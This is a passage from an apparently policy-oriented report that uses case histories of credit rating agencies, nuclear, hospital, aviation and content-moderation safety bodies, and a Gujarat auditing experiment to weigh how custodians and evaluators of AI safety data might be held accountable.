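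Moody's still ranked bonds in the right order after 1975, so an A bond remained safer than a Baa bond, but the same letter stood for more risk than before. Standards fell more for small companies, whose defaults attract less attention and so do less harm to an agency's reputation. Fear of embarrassment seems to have kept Moody's more careful where outsiders were likely to notice a mistake.

The study cannot separate the effects of legal reliance and the barrier against new agencies, because the SEC created both at once. Legal recognition also does not always make an agency careless. Behr and colleagues cite research on Egan-Jones, a small agency paid by investors, whose ratings did not become less accurate after the SEC recognized it. Recognition may do more harm when the rated companies pay the agency.

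### Who pays, and do competitors help?

Investors originally paid for ratings by buying the agencies' manuals. Moody's began charging bond issuers in 1970, and S&P followed in July 1974, perhaps because photocopiers had made it easy to share a manual without paying. *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2011) used the four-year interval to test whether charging issuers led S&P to give higher ratings.

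One study compared Moody's and S&P's ratings of the same corporate bonds, issued between 1971 and 1978. While only Moody's charged issuers, its ratings were higher than S&P's. After S&P began charging issuers too, its ratings rose until the difference vanished. The average increase was about a fifth of a rating category, which lowered the interest rate by roughly a tenth of a percentage point and saved the average issuer about $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P raised its ratings only for bonds where it had more to gain from pleasing the issuer, such as those likely to bring higher fees.

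This is a strong design, because a change in the economy or in the bonds themselves should have affected both agencies, and the SEC's 1975 decision applied to both. But the study measures how generous the ratings were, not how accurate they were, and S&P could have been too strict before the switch. It also covers only one switch by one company half a century ago, so it is weaker evidence than a randomized experiment, such as the one in which researchers changed how factories in Gujarat, India, paid their pollution auditors.

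Charging investors does not remove the conflict of interest. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarizes a study that found signs that ratings tilted toward the interests of the investors who paid for them, though less so when the rated company had sophisticated shareholders. The Progressive Policy Institute, a think tank, argues that payment by issuers produces a stronger and less biased signal than payment by investors or a government sponsor would. Likewise, an AI evaluator that replaced developers' fees with donations or customers' subscriptions would have an incentive to please its donors or customers instead.

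More competition may not be a better remedy. *How did increased competition affect credit ratings?* (Becker and Milbourn, 2011) examines the growth of Fitch, which took market share from Moody's and S&P at different speeds in different industries. As Fitch's share grew, Moody's and S&P issued higher ratings that matched bond yields less closely and predicted defaults less well, probably because an issuer with a choice of agencies can favor the most generous one. But Fitch may have grown fastest in industries that differed in other ways. Bae, Kang and Wang (2015) adjusted for such differences and found no link between Fitch's share and the level of ratings.

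Competition from Egan-Jones had a better effect. Marandola and Mossucca cite the economist Han Xia's finding that S&P's ratings improved for companies that Egan-Jones also covered. Fitch depended on the same customers as its competitors, while Egan-Jones could lose business by rating an issuer too generously. Five AI evaluators that all need the same developers' permission would be in Fitch's position, and might compete to be the least demanding.

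### Mortgage ratings before 2008

The agencies' most damaging mistakes concerned securities built from home loans. A bank would pool thousands of mortgages and divide the right to the payments into layers. Holders of the top, safest layer were paid first, and the lower layers absorbed the first losses. The agencies gave many of the top layers their highest grade, triple-A.

Regulation made those grades valuable. According to the Mercatus Center, a bank needed capital worth 1.6 percent of a mortgage security's value if the security was rated AA or better, but 4 percent for a lower-rated security or for the mortgages themselves. Buyers and sellers could therefore both prefer a generous rating, while the public, which later bore much of the cost, had no part in the transaction.

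The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the crisis, reported in 2011 that Moody's had rated nearly 45,000 mortgage-related securities triple-A between 2000 and 2007. Of those it rated triple-A in 2006, it eventually downgraded 83 percent. A Senate subcommittee reported the same year that the agencies had cut more than 90 percent of the triple-A ratings on subprime mortgage securities from 2006 and 2007 to speculative grade. (Subprime loans go to borrowers with weak credit records.)

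A downgraded security has not necessarily defaulted, and the Progressive Policy Institute points out that higher-rated mortgage securities still defaulted less often than lower-rated ones over ten years. But a bank that set aside too little capital needed to know how risky its securities were, which it could not learn from a correct ranking. An AI evaluator could make a similar mistake by correctly ranking five models from safest to most dangerous without noticing that all five were too dangerous to release.

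### Free speech and the threat of lawsuits

For decades, investors and issuers who blamed an agency for their losses had little success in court. The agencies argued that a rating is an opinion about the future and that the First Amendment protects it like a newspaper editorial. In 1993, for example, Moody's published an unfavorable comment on a Colorado school district's bonds, although the district had hired other agencies. The district sued, claiming the comment had raised its borrowing costs. A federal appeals court ruled for Moody's in 1999 because the district had not identified a provably false statement.

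Critics' most direct accusations that an agency exploited its position also concern unrequested ratings. Issuers complained that Moody's used them to pressure potential clients into hiring it, and the Justice Department investigated. Marandola and Mossucca cite a study which found that Moody's dominance of the market for rating local government bonds weakened between 1993 and 1997 in response to the investigation. The department brought no antitrust case, so the accusation remains unproven, but customers who had alternatives could evidently punish an agency they distrusted.

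The free-speech defense weakened after the crisis. In 2009 a federal judge in New York refused to apply it to ratings that the agencies gave only to a small group of investors. By that reasoning, a custodian that shares its assessments privately could have less protection than one that publishes them, but an outsider who never sees an assessment would struggle to sue over it.

The federal government had more success. According to the Mercatus Center, the government sued S&P for $5 billion in February 2013, alleging that the company had inflated mortgage ratings and misled investors between 2004 and 2007. S&P argued that its public claims of objectivity were too vague for investors to rely on, but the judge rejected that argument. In 2015 the company settled with the Justice Department and a group of states for $1.375 billion, without admitting it had broken the law. The government could impose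 a serious penalty on a private gatekeeper, but doing so took most of a decade after the ratings failed.

### Reforms after the crisis

Congress tried several remedies in the Dodd-Frank Act, including telling federal agencies to remove ratings from their rules. Kruck found that the agencies largely failed to do so. Even removing every legal reference would not have ended the dependence on ratings. Ederington and colleagues note that private contracts also rely on them, for example by requiring a borrower to repay a loan early or put up more collateral after a downgrade.

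Congress also made the agencies easier to sue, partly by ending an exemption that had shielded them from liability as experts when a company quoted their ratings in the official documents for a bond sale. The agencies responded by refusing to let companies quote them. SEC rules required those documents to include ratings for some securities backed by loans, so sales of these securities stalled. Within days the SEC gave way and said it would not act against issuers that left the ratings out, and it later extended that promise indefinitely.

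The threat of liability may have made ratings less reliable. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang (2015) compared corporate bond ratings before and after the act. According to a summary by Ederington and colleagues, they found that the agencies issued lower ratings and more false warnings after the act, and that downgrades became less informative. Reason's *Fed Regs Fail* (2015) reports that they attributed these changes to fear of penalties, which made the agencies too cautious. An agency can be sued for giving a high rating to a company that later defaults, but is seldom sued for giving a low rating to one that survives.

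That explanation is plausible, but the data do not isolate it, because the same act ended the agencies' access to confidential information, which would also make their downgrades less informative. Dimitrov, Palia and Tang studied ratings from 2006 to 2012, so the "after" period was short and followed a severe crisis. They also examined corporate bonds, although the worst failures had involved mortgage securities. Jankowitsch, Ottonello and Subrahmanyam (2015) found that rating changes gave bond investors little information even before the crisis, so the earlier standard was not high.

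If fear of blame does make evaluators too cautious, liability could have a similar effect on custodians of AI safety data. A custodian that people could sue for missing a danger, but not for raising a false alarm, might warn so often that officials stopped listening.

Supervision has also grown. A 2006 law gave the SEC formal powers over recognized agencies but barred it from regulating the substance of their ratings or the methods behind them. Dodd-Frank added an office within the SEC that must examine each agency every year and publish a summary of its main findings. In September 2024 the SEC fined six agencies more than $49 million in total, including $20 million each for Moody's and S&P, for failing to preserve employees' electronic messages. The fines did not concern the quality of the ratings, though investigators may need such messages to learn why an agency chose a rating.

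In Europe, the European Securities and Markets Authority took over supervision of the agencies in July 2011. *Market Impact under a New Regulatory Regime* (Alsakka, ap Gwilym and colleagues, 2014) compares how markets responded to rating news before and after that change and finds mixed results. The European Court of Auditors, which reviews EU bodies, concluded in 2015 that the authority had laid good foundations but that its supervision was not yet fully effective. The authority has since fined several agencies, including Fitch, which it fined about €5 million in 2019 over conflicts of interest. However, it too is not allowed to interfere with the content of a rating.

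Both supervisors can ask an agency to explain its procedures and can punish it for breaking rules, so the agencies are more accountable than they were in 2006. The bans on interfering with ratings protect against politicians using ratings to punish or favor borrowers, and against governments inflating the ratings of their own bonds. But the bans also mean that officials cannot order an agency to correct a rating they believe is wrong.

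### What nobody can check about an AI custodian

All these studies rely on evidence that would often be missing for AI safety data. Behr and colleagues could count defaults because the ratings were public and the borrowers either paid or did not. Outsiders can rarely compare a custodian's warnings with later events, because the warnings are often confidential and the successful ones prevent the attacks that would have confirmed them.

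The worst events are also rare. Suppose two evaluators each approve 100 models. Each model the careful evaluator approves has a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing a disaster, and each model the careless one approves has a 2 in 1,000 chance. The chance of no disasters would be about 90 percent for the careful evaluator and about 82 percent for the careless one. Years of results might not reveal which evaluator was approving models with twice the risk. Behr and colleagues, by contrast, had 2,466 observations and more than 12 years of defaults.

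One advantage AI evaluators have over rating agencies is that a second team can repeat their tests on the same model, if the developer gives it access. Nobody can rerun the economy to see whether a company would have defaulted under slightly different conditions. Supervisors could also plant known flaws in a test system and count how many an evaluator finds. This would measure the evaluator's skill without waiting for a disaster, but not its willingness to report a real flaw that a developer wanted to hide.

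## Case histories of bodies that hold confidential safety data

Supporters of keeping safety data secret argue that people admit mistakes more readily when nobody can use the admission against them. Critics reply that secrecy also hides the custodian's own failures. Bodies in nuclear power, health care, aviation and social media have held confidential safety data for years, and their histories contain some evidence for both views.

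### Nuclear plants and their secret grades

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. American utilities responded by founding the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which evaluates the country's commercial nuclear plants and warns their operators about malfunctions elsewhere. INPO visited each plant about every 17 months, according to the Government Accountability Office's *NRC's Relationship With the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations* (1991). INPO's standards are higher than the legal minimum, but it cannot fine a utility or order a plant to close.

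INPO's influence over a utility comes from the other utilities. It grades each plant and keeps the evaluation confidential. But according to Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power*, chief executives see the plants ranked from best to worst in a closed session every year. Industry slides on the website of the think tank CSIS say that INPO can also take an unresolved problem to a company's board, and that a plant's rating affects its insurance premiums.

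James Ellis, a former head of INPO, listed confidentiality under the heading "accountability" in slides for Stanford's CISAC, a research center on international security. Confidentiality fits Bovens's definition of accountability if the forum is a group of chief executives. They can question a colleague about a bad grade, and the insurer can make the company pay for it, but people who live near the plant can do neither.

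*Hostages of Each Other* (Rees, 1994) considers self-regulation by nuclear utilities a surprising success. The title refers to the utilities' belief that a serious accident at any plant would endanger all of them. Most utilities were then regional monopolies, so a company lost little by helping another run its reactors well. AI developers, however, compete for the same customers, so one might gain from a rival's embarrassment.

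INPO also works alongside a strong public regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses plants, inspects them and can shut them down. In 1991, GAO found no evidence that the NRC was using INPO's evaluations in place of its own inspections, although the NRC had cut back one type of team inspection in 1982 because INPO was doing similar work. The NRC's resident inspectors had to read INPO's evaluations, compare them with their own findings and make sure that the utility had reported any significant safety problem. They could not base enforcement on the evaluations or take them away, so the NRC had no copies for the public to request.

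The arrangement did keep some information from the public. About 12 times in two years, the NRC decided against issuing a public notice because INPO had already warned the industry in private. In February 1990, for example, NRC staff dropped a notice they were drafting about wrongly adjusted relief valves at three plants after INPO sent utilities a report on the same problem. Plant operators had been warned, and the utilities' own reports of such events remained public, but the public did not learn that the NRC thought the problem might affect other plants. The NRC was issuing about 90 notices a year, so the loss was fairly small. GAO still recommended that the NRC publish its notices whether or not INPO had already reported the problem.

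An advocacy group called the Critical Mass Energy Project tried to get INPO's reports through the Freedom of Information Act. INPO had shared them with the NRC since 1982, and the NRC refused to release them in 1984, according to a 1991 D.C. Circuit opinion. The appeals court had earlier asked a trial judge to decide whether disclosure would lower the quality of future reports or make the NRC less effective, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1990). The NRC therefore had to show that secrecy kept the reports candid, or at least helped the agency do its own work.

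In August 1992 the full appeals court removed that burden. Environmental Law Reporter's *Critical Mass Energy Project v. NRC* (1992) explains that the reports drew on candid comments from plant employees and that the court adopted a categorical rule. Under that rule, an agency can withhold commercial information that a company gives it voluntarily and would not customarily release to the public. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 1993, according to the Justice Department.

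Critical Mass had warned that agencies and companies could arrange "voluntary" submissions to keep information from the public. The judges answered that the act does not require an agency to use its powers to make as much information public as possible. The same reasoning could cover test results that an AI developer volunteers to a federal agency, in which case government custody would do little to help citizens see the data.

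INPO's private criticism did not always work on its own. In March 1987 the NRC shut down the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania after learning that operators had slept on duty. INPO had complained about the plant's management for years without lasting improvement. After the shutdown, INPO told the utility's board that the company's recovery plan was inadequate, and the top executives soon left. The board apparently took INPO more seriously once a regulator had closed the plant.

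INPO's effect on the safety of American reactors is hard to measure. The NRC also tightened its rules after Three Mile Island, operators gained experience, and there is no similar industry without INPO for comparison. Outsiders cannot check whether INPO's grades predicted trouble, because the grades are secret. In 2010, after the Deepwater Horizon spill, a presidential commission considered INPO as a model for offshore oil drilling. Claims Journal (2010) reported that the commission's co-chair, Bill Reilly, said any such body would have to supplement strong federal regulation.

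### Hospital inspections that the government repeated

The Joint Commission is a private nonprofit that inspects and accredits most American hospitals, which pay it for the service. Its accreditation counts as proof that a hospital meets the safety requirements of Medicare, the public insurance program for older Americans. A hospital can choose inspection by a state agency instead.

Anyone can find out whether a hospital is accredited, but federal law generally forbids the Medicare agency to release accreditors' inspection reports. State inspectors' findings are public. In 2017 the agency proposed making accreditors publish their reports, then dropped the plan within months.

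The Medicare agency checks the Joint Commission's work by sending state inspectors to a sample of accredited hospitals and comparing the results. GAO's *Medicare* (2004) used these comparisons to examine 500 hospitals inspected between 2000 and 2002. State inspectors found 241 serious deficiencies, and the Joint Commission had missed 167 of them, or 69 percent, according to the Associated Press. Many concerned fire safety, but others involved poor care, including at a Texas hospital where a patient had died after receiving a double dose of narcotics.

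The Joint Commission's president, Dennis O'Leary, told American Medical News (2004) that the findings were misleading. He said state inspectors had found the same hospitals in compliance with 98 percent of Medicare's requirements, and the Joint Commission had since adopted a new inspection process. Both percentages are right. With roughly 22 requirements for each of 500 hospitals, the state inspectors made about 11,000 judgments and found 241 failures, or 2.2 percent. But the 98 percent figure measures how well the hospitals complied, not how well the Joint Commission detected failures. An inspector who passed every hospital on every requirement without visiting any of them would also have agreed with the state about 98 percent of the time.

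A second visit may turn up a problem that did not exist during the first. The Medicare agency tried to account for this by considering whether each deficiency had probably existed when the Joint Commission visited. GAO also acknowledged that it had studied only one part of the Joint Commission's work.

The government could see these failures but could do little about them. Congress had written the Joint Commission's role into the 1965 Medicare law, so the agency had no power to restrict or withdraw it. Congress ended that special status in 2008, and the Joint Commission must now apply to the agency for recognition, as other accreditors do.

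Missed deficiencies matter most if they harm patients. In a 2018 *BMJ* paper, Lam and colleagues studied 4.2 million Medicare patients at 4,400 hospitals. Private bodies, mainly the Joint Commission, had accredited 3,337 of them, and state agencies had reviewed the other 1,063. Healthcare Dive reported the death rates in the table below, which cover 15 medical and six surgical conditions.

| Outcome within 30 days | Accredited hospitals | State-reviewed hospitals |
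|---|---|---|
| Deaths, medical conditions | 10.2% | 10.6% |
| Deaths, surgical conditions | 2.4% | 2.4% |
| Readmissions, medical conditions | 22.4% | 23.2% |
| Readmissions, surgical conditions | 15.9% | 15.6% |

Only the difference in medical readmissions met the study's threshold for statistical significance. Patients gave the state-reviewed hospitals slightly better ratings.

Pellegrini (2019), a surgeon, objected that the two groups of hospitals were too different to compare. Of the state-reviewed hospitals, 93 percent had fewer than 100 beds, while 66 percent of those with Joint Commission accreditation had more than 100. Large hospitals tend to treat sicker patients, and billing records may not capture how sick they are, which could hide a benefit of accreditation. *Hospital Performance Trends on National Quality Measures* (Schmaltz, Williams and colleagues, 2011) found that accredited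 hospitals more often followed recommended treatment and had improved faster since 2004. But four of its five authors worked for the Joint Commission, and the study measured what hospitals did for patients, not how the patients fared.

*Patient Mortality During Unannounced Accreditation Surveys at US Hospitals* compared each of 1,984 hospitals with itself from 2008 to 2012, so that differences between hospitals would not distort the result. Among patients admitted during an inspection, 7.03 percent died within 30 days, compared with 7.21 percent of those admitted in the three weeks before and after. The hospitals did not know the inspection dates beforehand, so the inspectors' presence probably caused at least part of the drop. The difference also suggests that some of the benefit ended when the inspectors left.

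None of these studies can show what would happen without inspections, because every hospital in them had some kind of inspector. Lam and colleagues in effect compared private inspectors with public ones and found little difference in results. Competition among private inspectors may not matter much either. *Hospital Accreditation Type and Patient Safety Outcomes*, a 2026 comparison of the Joint Commission with a rival called DNV, found an advantage for the Joint Commission in heart failure deaths but few other differences.

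### Near misses over the Potomac

On January 29, 2025, an Army helicopter and an American Airlines regional jet collided near Ronald Reagan Washington National Airport, killing all 67 people on both aircraft. Within weeks, investigators learned that airliners and helicopters had come close to each other there 15,214 times in just over three years.

The figure came from Aviation Safety Information Analysis and Sharing (ASIAS), a program that pools data from airlines and the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA). MITRE, a nonprofit, removes identifying details, analyzes the data and returns the results to participants. By 2024 the program had more than 250 participants, including 45 airlines. Participants can see the group's combined data but not one another's records.

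Even the government's accident investigators have limited access. *Midair Collision over the Potomac River* (2026), the final report of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), describes the agency's 2012 agreement with the program's executive board. The NTSB may request data only about specific accidents involving US airlines, so it cannot get the data in time to prevent them. The executive board must approve each request, and must approve again before the NTSB publishes what it receives.

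ASIAS was one of several places where warnings had accumulated.

| Source | Who could use it before the collision | Evidence of risk near the airport |
|---|---|---|
| Pilots' voluntary reports to airlines | Airlines; ASIAS in combined form | About 18 close calls with helicopters a year, 2020–2024 |
| Collision alarms recorded on airliners | Airlines; ASIAS in combined form | 78 alarms ordering pilots to climb or descend because of a helicopter, 2021–2024 |
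| Automated screening of radar data | FAA and ASIAS | The 15,214 encounters, each within about a mile sideways and 400 feet vertically |
| Radar records of flight paths | FAA | 348 encounters within 500 feet on two helicopter routes, 2018 to early 2025 |
| NASA's confidential reporting system | Anyone | 33 close calls between 1988 and 2024 |
| Army near-miss reports | Army | None |

Secrecy explains part of the failure. PSA, the airline that operated the jet, could not see the FAA's radar measurements and received results from ASIAS three to six months late. Helicopter operators often did not know that they had set off an airliner's alarm. Homendy (2026) told Congress in *On The NTSB Final Report on the DCA Midair Collision* that one operator changed its procedures when it found out.

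But the FAA had nearly all the data and did not act on them. Homendy, who chairs the NTSB, said in March 2025 that the FAA could have used the information "any time", FlightGlobal reported. The automated system flagged 874 events in the area for human review over three years. FAA reviewers mainly checked whether anyone had broken a rule, and they classified none of the events as a near midair collision. Nobody had settled how close was too close, and neither the FAA nor ASIAS routinely added up the encounters to look for a pattern.

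Controllers at the airport had also identified the danger without any database. After a near collision in 2013, a group of them proposed moving or closing the stretch of helicopter route where the 2025 accident happened. Members later recalled that senior managers never explained why they had done neither. The group then asked the FAA to mark dangerous spots on the helicopter chart. The FAA refused because its rules used the term "hotspot" for places on the ground. A former safety analyst at the tower told investigators that managers had discouraged reports that made the facility look bad, and that raising concerns had led to retaliation.

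According to the NTSB, the probable cause included the FAA's failure to review its routes and data regularly and to act on recommendations. The NTSB wants the FAA to create a public database of close encounters and to promptly notify everyone involved in one. It also asked the Transportation Department's inspector general to audit how control towers share data and to publish the results.

The pattern was harder to see before the accident. Many of the 15,214 encounters were legal, because controllers routinely let helicopter pilots keep clear of airliners by sight. Collision alarms ordering pilots to climb or descend were less common at this airport than nationally, at 13.9 per 10,000 flights against 21.7, and the airport ranked 114th out of 257 by that measure. However, the alarms switch off below 900 feet during descent, and the aircraft collided at about 278 feet. ASIAS had identified some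 risk farther up and down the river, but its alarm data could not show what was happening closer to the runway.

One collision also does not show that confidential sharing fails in general. After 2009, no American airliner was in a crash that killed dozens of people until January 2025. ASIAS may have contributed to that record, along with better aircraft and training, but the collision investigation cannot establish how much.

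### A shared list of terrorist content

In 2016 large social media companies announced a shared database to help them find terrorist images and videos. The Global Internet Forum to Counter Terrorism (GIFCT), which they founded, runs it. The database holds hashes, which are digital fingerprints that let a company recognize a copy of a file without having the original. Once a member adds a hash, the others can search their own services for the same material.

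*The Rise of Content Cartels* (Douek, 2020) describes a closed system in which only members knew what was in the database and who had put it there. No independent body audited it, and people whose posts were removed had no way to challenge an entry. Douek calls this kind of arrangement, in which platforms agree to remove material together without adequate oversight, a "content cartel".

The main objection is that cooperation spreads the effects of a bad decision and makes it harder to trace. If one company wrongly labels a video as terrorist propaganda, the video may vanish from many services, and the person who posted it will not know which company is responsible. Small companies are the least likely to catch the mistake. The forum does not require them to delete a match, but few have the resources to review each one, so they tend to adopt the largest companies' judgments. Users may then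 assume that the companies reached the same decision independently.

Joint action can also look more impressive than it is. In March 2019 a gunman livestreamed a massacre at mosques in Christchurch, New Zealand. Forum members later announced that they had added more than 800 hashes of the footage. Outsiders could not tell how many copies had escaped detection, or whether some of the hashes came from news reports. Douek notes that counting hashes rewards companies for adding entries regardless of whether they are correct.

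Members can point to benefits. JustPaste.it, a file-sharing site that one man ran from Poland, had become popular with supporters of the Islamic State. He could not judge posts in Arabic and might have had to block the language altogether. The database gave him a narrower way to deal with terrorist material. The companies also have a reason for secrecy, since a full list of what they can detect would help terrorists avoid detection.

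The forum has since answered some of the criticism. In 2019 its members promised to make it independent, and the next year it became a separate nonprofit with its own director. It set up an Independent Advisory Committee that includes officials and outside experts, and in 2021 it published a human rights assessment by the consultancy BSR. These changes gave more people a chance to question the forum but little power over it, because the committee only advises and member companies kept control of the operating board.

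No government agency supervises GIFCT, but governments have shaped it from the start. The companies hesitated to build the database, partly because one technology executive expected governments to "all come knocking" once they heard of it. They built it after European lawmakers threatened legislation, and expanded it after the Christchurch attacks. This degree of government influence comes close to absorption by the state. A citizen who could challenge a law banning a video would struggle to challenge a company's voluntary decision to remove it.

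The error rate of the forum's database is unknown, and most of Douek's examples of mistakes come from elsewhere. YouTube deleted more than 100,000 videos from a group that preserves evidence of abuses in Syria, and a French police unit told the Internet Archive that a collection of Grateful Dead recordings was terrorist propaganda. These errors show how difficult such judgments are.

### Candor and supervision compared

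The argument that secrecy encourages candor hardly applies to GIFCT, whose members share other people's posts rather than their own failings. It is more persuasive for nuclear plants and airlines. Between February 2020 and October 2024, according to the NTSB, pilots filed 16,116 reports about the Washington airport under a program that protects them from discipline. Nobody knows how many they would have filed without that protection, but probably fewer.

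Protecting people who report was not enough, though. The Army encouraged its personnel to report near misses, but its system contained no reports from the area. Many helicopter crews could not have reported alarming an airliner, because nobody had told them they had done so.

People can also report candidly when the findings are made public. NASA has collected confidential reports for the FAA since 1976. It removes names and publishes the reports, and the FAA may not use them in enforcement. A government custodian can therefore protect the person who admits a mistake and still warn others about the hazard. If the details are dangerous, as with a jailbreak, an AI custodian could still publish how serious the flaw was and whether the developer had fixed it.

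The Joint Commission has the worst figures of these bodies, partly because someone else repeated its inspections. The NRC compared INPO's evaluations with its own findings but didn't publish an error rate, and nobody outside GIFCT could check its entries. If another inspector had revisited nuclear plants and published the differences, INPO might look better or worse than its reputation. A custodian should not get credit for having no recorded failures if nobody has checked its work this way.

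Government supervision alone did not determine whether secrecy hid failure. The NRC inspected plants itself and could close them, so it did not need INPO's permission to find a problem or act on it. The Medicare agency could detect the Joint Commission's mistakes but for decades could not withdraw the Commission's authority. The FAA had both the data and the power to move a helicopter route, but did not move it. In that case, no one had a duty to look for the pattern and answer for ignoring it. Outside investigators provided some of that accountability only after 67 people had died.

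The companies' incentives mattered too. Utilities had reason to fear one another's accidents, while a hospital loses little when another hospital fails an inspection. AI developers may be somewhere in between. They are rivals, but the federal interventions of June 2026 affected OpenAI as well as Anthropic. If developers expected to share such consequences, those in the Frontier Model Forum would have a reason to press one another as utilities do. They would have to do so without an American regulator that can enter their laboratories as the NRC can enter a nuclear plant.

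## Experiments and surveys on auditors and public trust

In a study of pollution auditors in the Indian state of Gujarat, economists directly tested how the same inspectors would behave under different rules, which the histories of INPO and the Joint Commission cannot show.

### The Gujarat experiment

In 1996 Gujarat's High Court began requiring factories with a high potential to pollute to submit a yearly audit. Auditors visit each factory in three seasons, measure its air and water pollution, and report to the factory and to the state regulator, the Gujarat Pollution Control Board.

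The plants ordinarily chose and paid their auditors. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013) explain in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* that this rewarded auditors who became known for leniency. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, less than the usual cost of taking and analyzing the measurements, so some auditors had evidently not taken them all.

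Duflo and colleagues worked with the regulator to change these rules for 233 randomly chosen plants in 2009 and 2010. Another 240 plants kept the usual arrangement.

| | Usual arrangement | Reformed arrangement |
|---|---|---|
| Who chose the auditor | The plant | The researchers, at random |
| Who paid | The plant, about 24,000 rupees on average | A central fund, 45,000 rupees |
| Repeat measurements | None that auditors had been told about | A random 20 percent of readings, unannounced |
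| Bonus for accuracy | None | In the second year only |
| Readings that auditors falsely reported as legal | 29 percent | About 5 percent |

Engineering colleges that did not audit these plants took the repeat measurements, usually within a couple of weeks of the auditor's visit. In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, and the least accurate quarter earned 35,000.

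Near the end of the experiment, the colleges also checked a sample of the plants that were under the usual arrangement. They found about 56 percent of readings within the legal limits, but auditors had reported almost 85 percent, a gap of 29 points. At the reformed plants, the colleges found about 62 percent and auditors had reported about 67 percent. The reform therefore cut false reports of compliance by about 80 percent.

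Nine audit firms worked under both the old and the reformed rules in the first year, and fifteen did in the second. The same firms were 18 percentage points less likely to report a reading as legal when they worked under the reformed rules, so the reform's effect did not come from selecting more honest auditors.

The reformed plants also cut their pollution, which about six months after the last audits averaged 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants. (A standard deviation measures how widely readings vary.) A few very dirty plants in the comparison group account for part of this difference, which shrinks to 0.11 if the most extreme 1 percent of readings are capped. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly changed, because the dirtiest plants made most of the reductions and many remained over the limit.

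Those plants had the most to fear from an honest report. The regulator threatened a plant with closure or cut off its utilities more than 70 percent of the time when its own inspectors found pollution above ten times the limit, but less than 10 percent of the time when pollution was under one and a half times the limit.

### Four changes at once

Every reformed plant received all four changes, so the experiment cannot show which of them made auditors more honest. The results would look the same whether the improvement came entirely from the repeat measurements or entirely from random assignment. Testing every combination of the changes would have split the plants into 16 groups of about 30, and Duflo and colleagues judged their sample too small to test the parts separately.

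They also doubt that some parts would work on their own. An auditor who was paid more but never checked could keep the extra money and go on inventing readings. If plants still chose their auditors, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, even if some of their readings were rechecked.

The bonus started a year later than the rest of the reforms, and auditors' pollution readings at the reformed plants jumped just as it began, which suggests that it helped. But the experiment did not randomize the bonus separately, so this is weaker evidence than the main comparison.

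The Gujarat experiment does not show that paying AI evaluators from a central fund would work if developers still chose them. Random assignment also requires enough qualified evaluators to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, and probably far fewer organizations can test a frontier model for dangerous capabilities.

### The state's role in Gujarat

The ordinary audits in Gujarat support the critics' fear of capture, because private auditors told the regulator what their clients wanted it to hear. But the same firms became much more truthful when someone checked their work and the plants they audited no longer controlled their pay. Voters gained no new power over the auditors, so better oversight can make a private body more honest without making it democratic.

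Both groups of auditors worked under a system in which the court had made audits compulsory and the regulator could revoke auditors' certification and close plants. In the year before the experiment, the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about 10 percent of the plants at least once. The experiment therefore cannot show how well the new checks would have worked without a regulator that could punish polluters.

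The experiment does show that government authority was not enough by itself. The ordinary auditors faced the same court order and the same threat of losing their certification, yet they filed false reports. The regulator considered the reports so unreliable that it barely reviewed them. Between 26 and 36 percent of plants in each group submitted no audit at all in a given year, despite the legal requirement.

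Under government custody, AI developers could still refuse tests unless the law required access and officials enforced it. Officials would also need someone to check their own testers. Duflo and colleagues warn that even the people taking repeat measurements might begin to collude with auditors over a period longer than two years.

### Responsible Care

The American chemical industry tried to regulate itself without such checks. In 1984, an accident at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged the whole industry's reputation. In 1989, the Chemical Manufacturers Association created Responsible Care, a program that all its members had to adopt.

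The program's codes contained more than 100 management practices but did not specify how much a company had to reduce its pollution. Companies assessed their own progress each year, and no outsider had to verify the assessments. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that persistently broke the rules, but it had not expelled anyone for this by the time King and Lenox (2000) published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions*.

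King and Lenox used federally required emissions reports from 3,606 chemical facilities, covering 1987 to 1996. They weighted emissions by toxicity and compared each facility with others of similar size in the same line of business.

Members were dirtier than comparable companies when the program began, and they did not improve faster afterward. In some analyses they improved more slowly, but that difference was no longer statistically significant once King and Lenox adjusted for lasting differences between companies.

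The industry's total emissions, weighted by toxicity, fell by nearly half over the period. The association could have called this a success if nobody had compared its members with other companies. King and Lenox suggest that joining could act as a "smoke screen" that made careless companies look careful. Membership in an AI safety forum could have the same effect.

This is weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment because companies chose whether to join. Members may have looked dirtier partly because they reported their emissions more carefully. The program may also have spurred nonmembers to improve, which would hide some of its benefit. The study did not cover accidents.

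King and Lenox conclude that self-regulation may need penalties imposed by "informed outsiders". They contrast the chemical program with INPO, which twice gave the NRC its own assessment of a plant, and the NRC ordered a shutdown in one case. King later added in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?* that effective programs rely on pressure from nongovernmental organizations or the threat of regulation, and that the more successful ones often use third parties to check compliance.

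The chemical industry moved partway in that direction. By 2002 it had replaced its old codes with a new management system and added a mandatory security program with third-party verification, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). But a former member of the association's Public Advisory Panel writes in *Environmental Ethics* that the panel was abolished in 2000 and its successor in 2006. A voluntary association can add outside scrutiny when it needs public approval and remove it later.

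### Whom Americans want to test AI

The public may not accept a private custodian even if its reports are honest. In 2025, Gallup asked American adults who should test AI systems before release, and let them choose more than one answer. Vigers and Lall report in *Americans Prioritize AI Safety and Data Security* that 72 percent chose independent experts, far more than chose the government or the companies.

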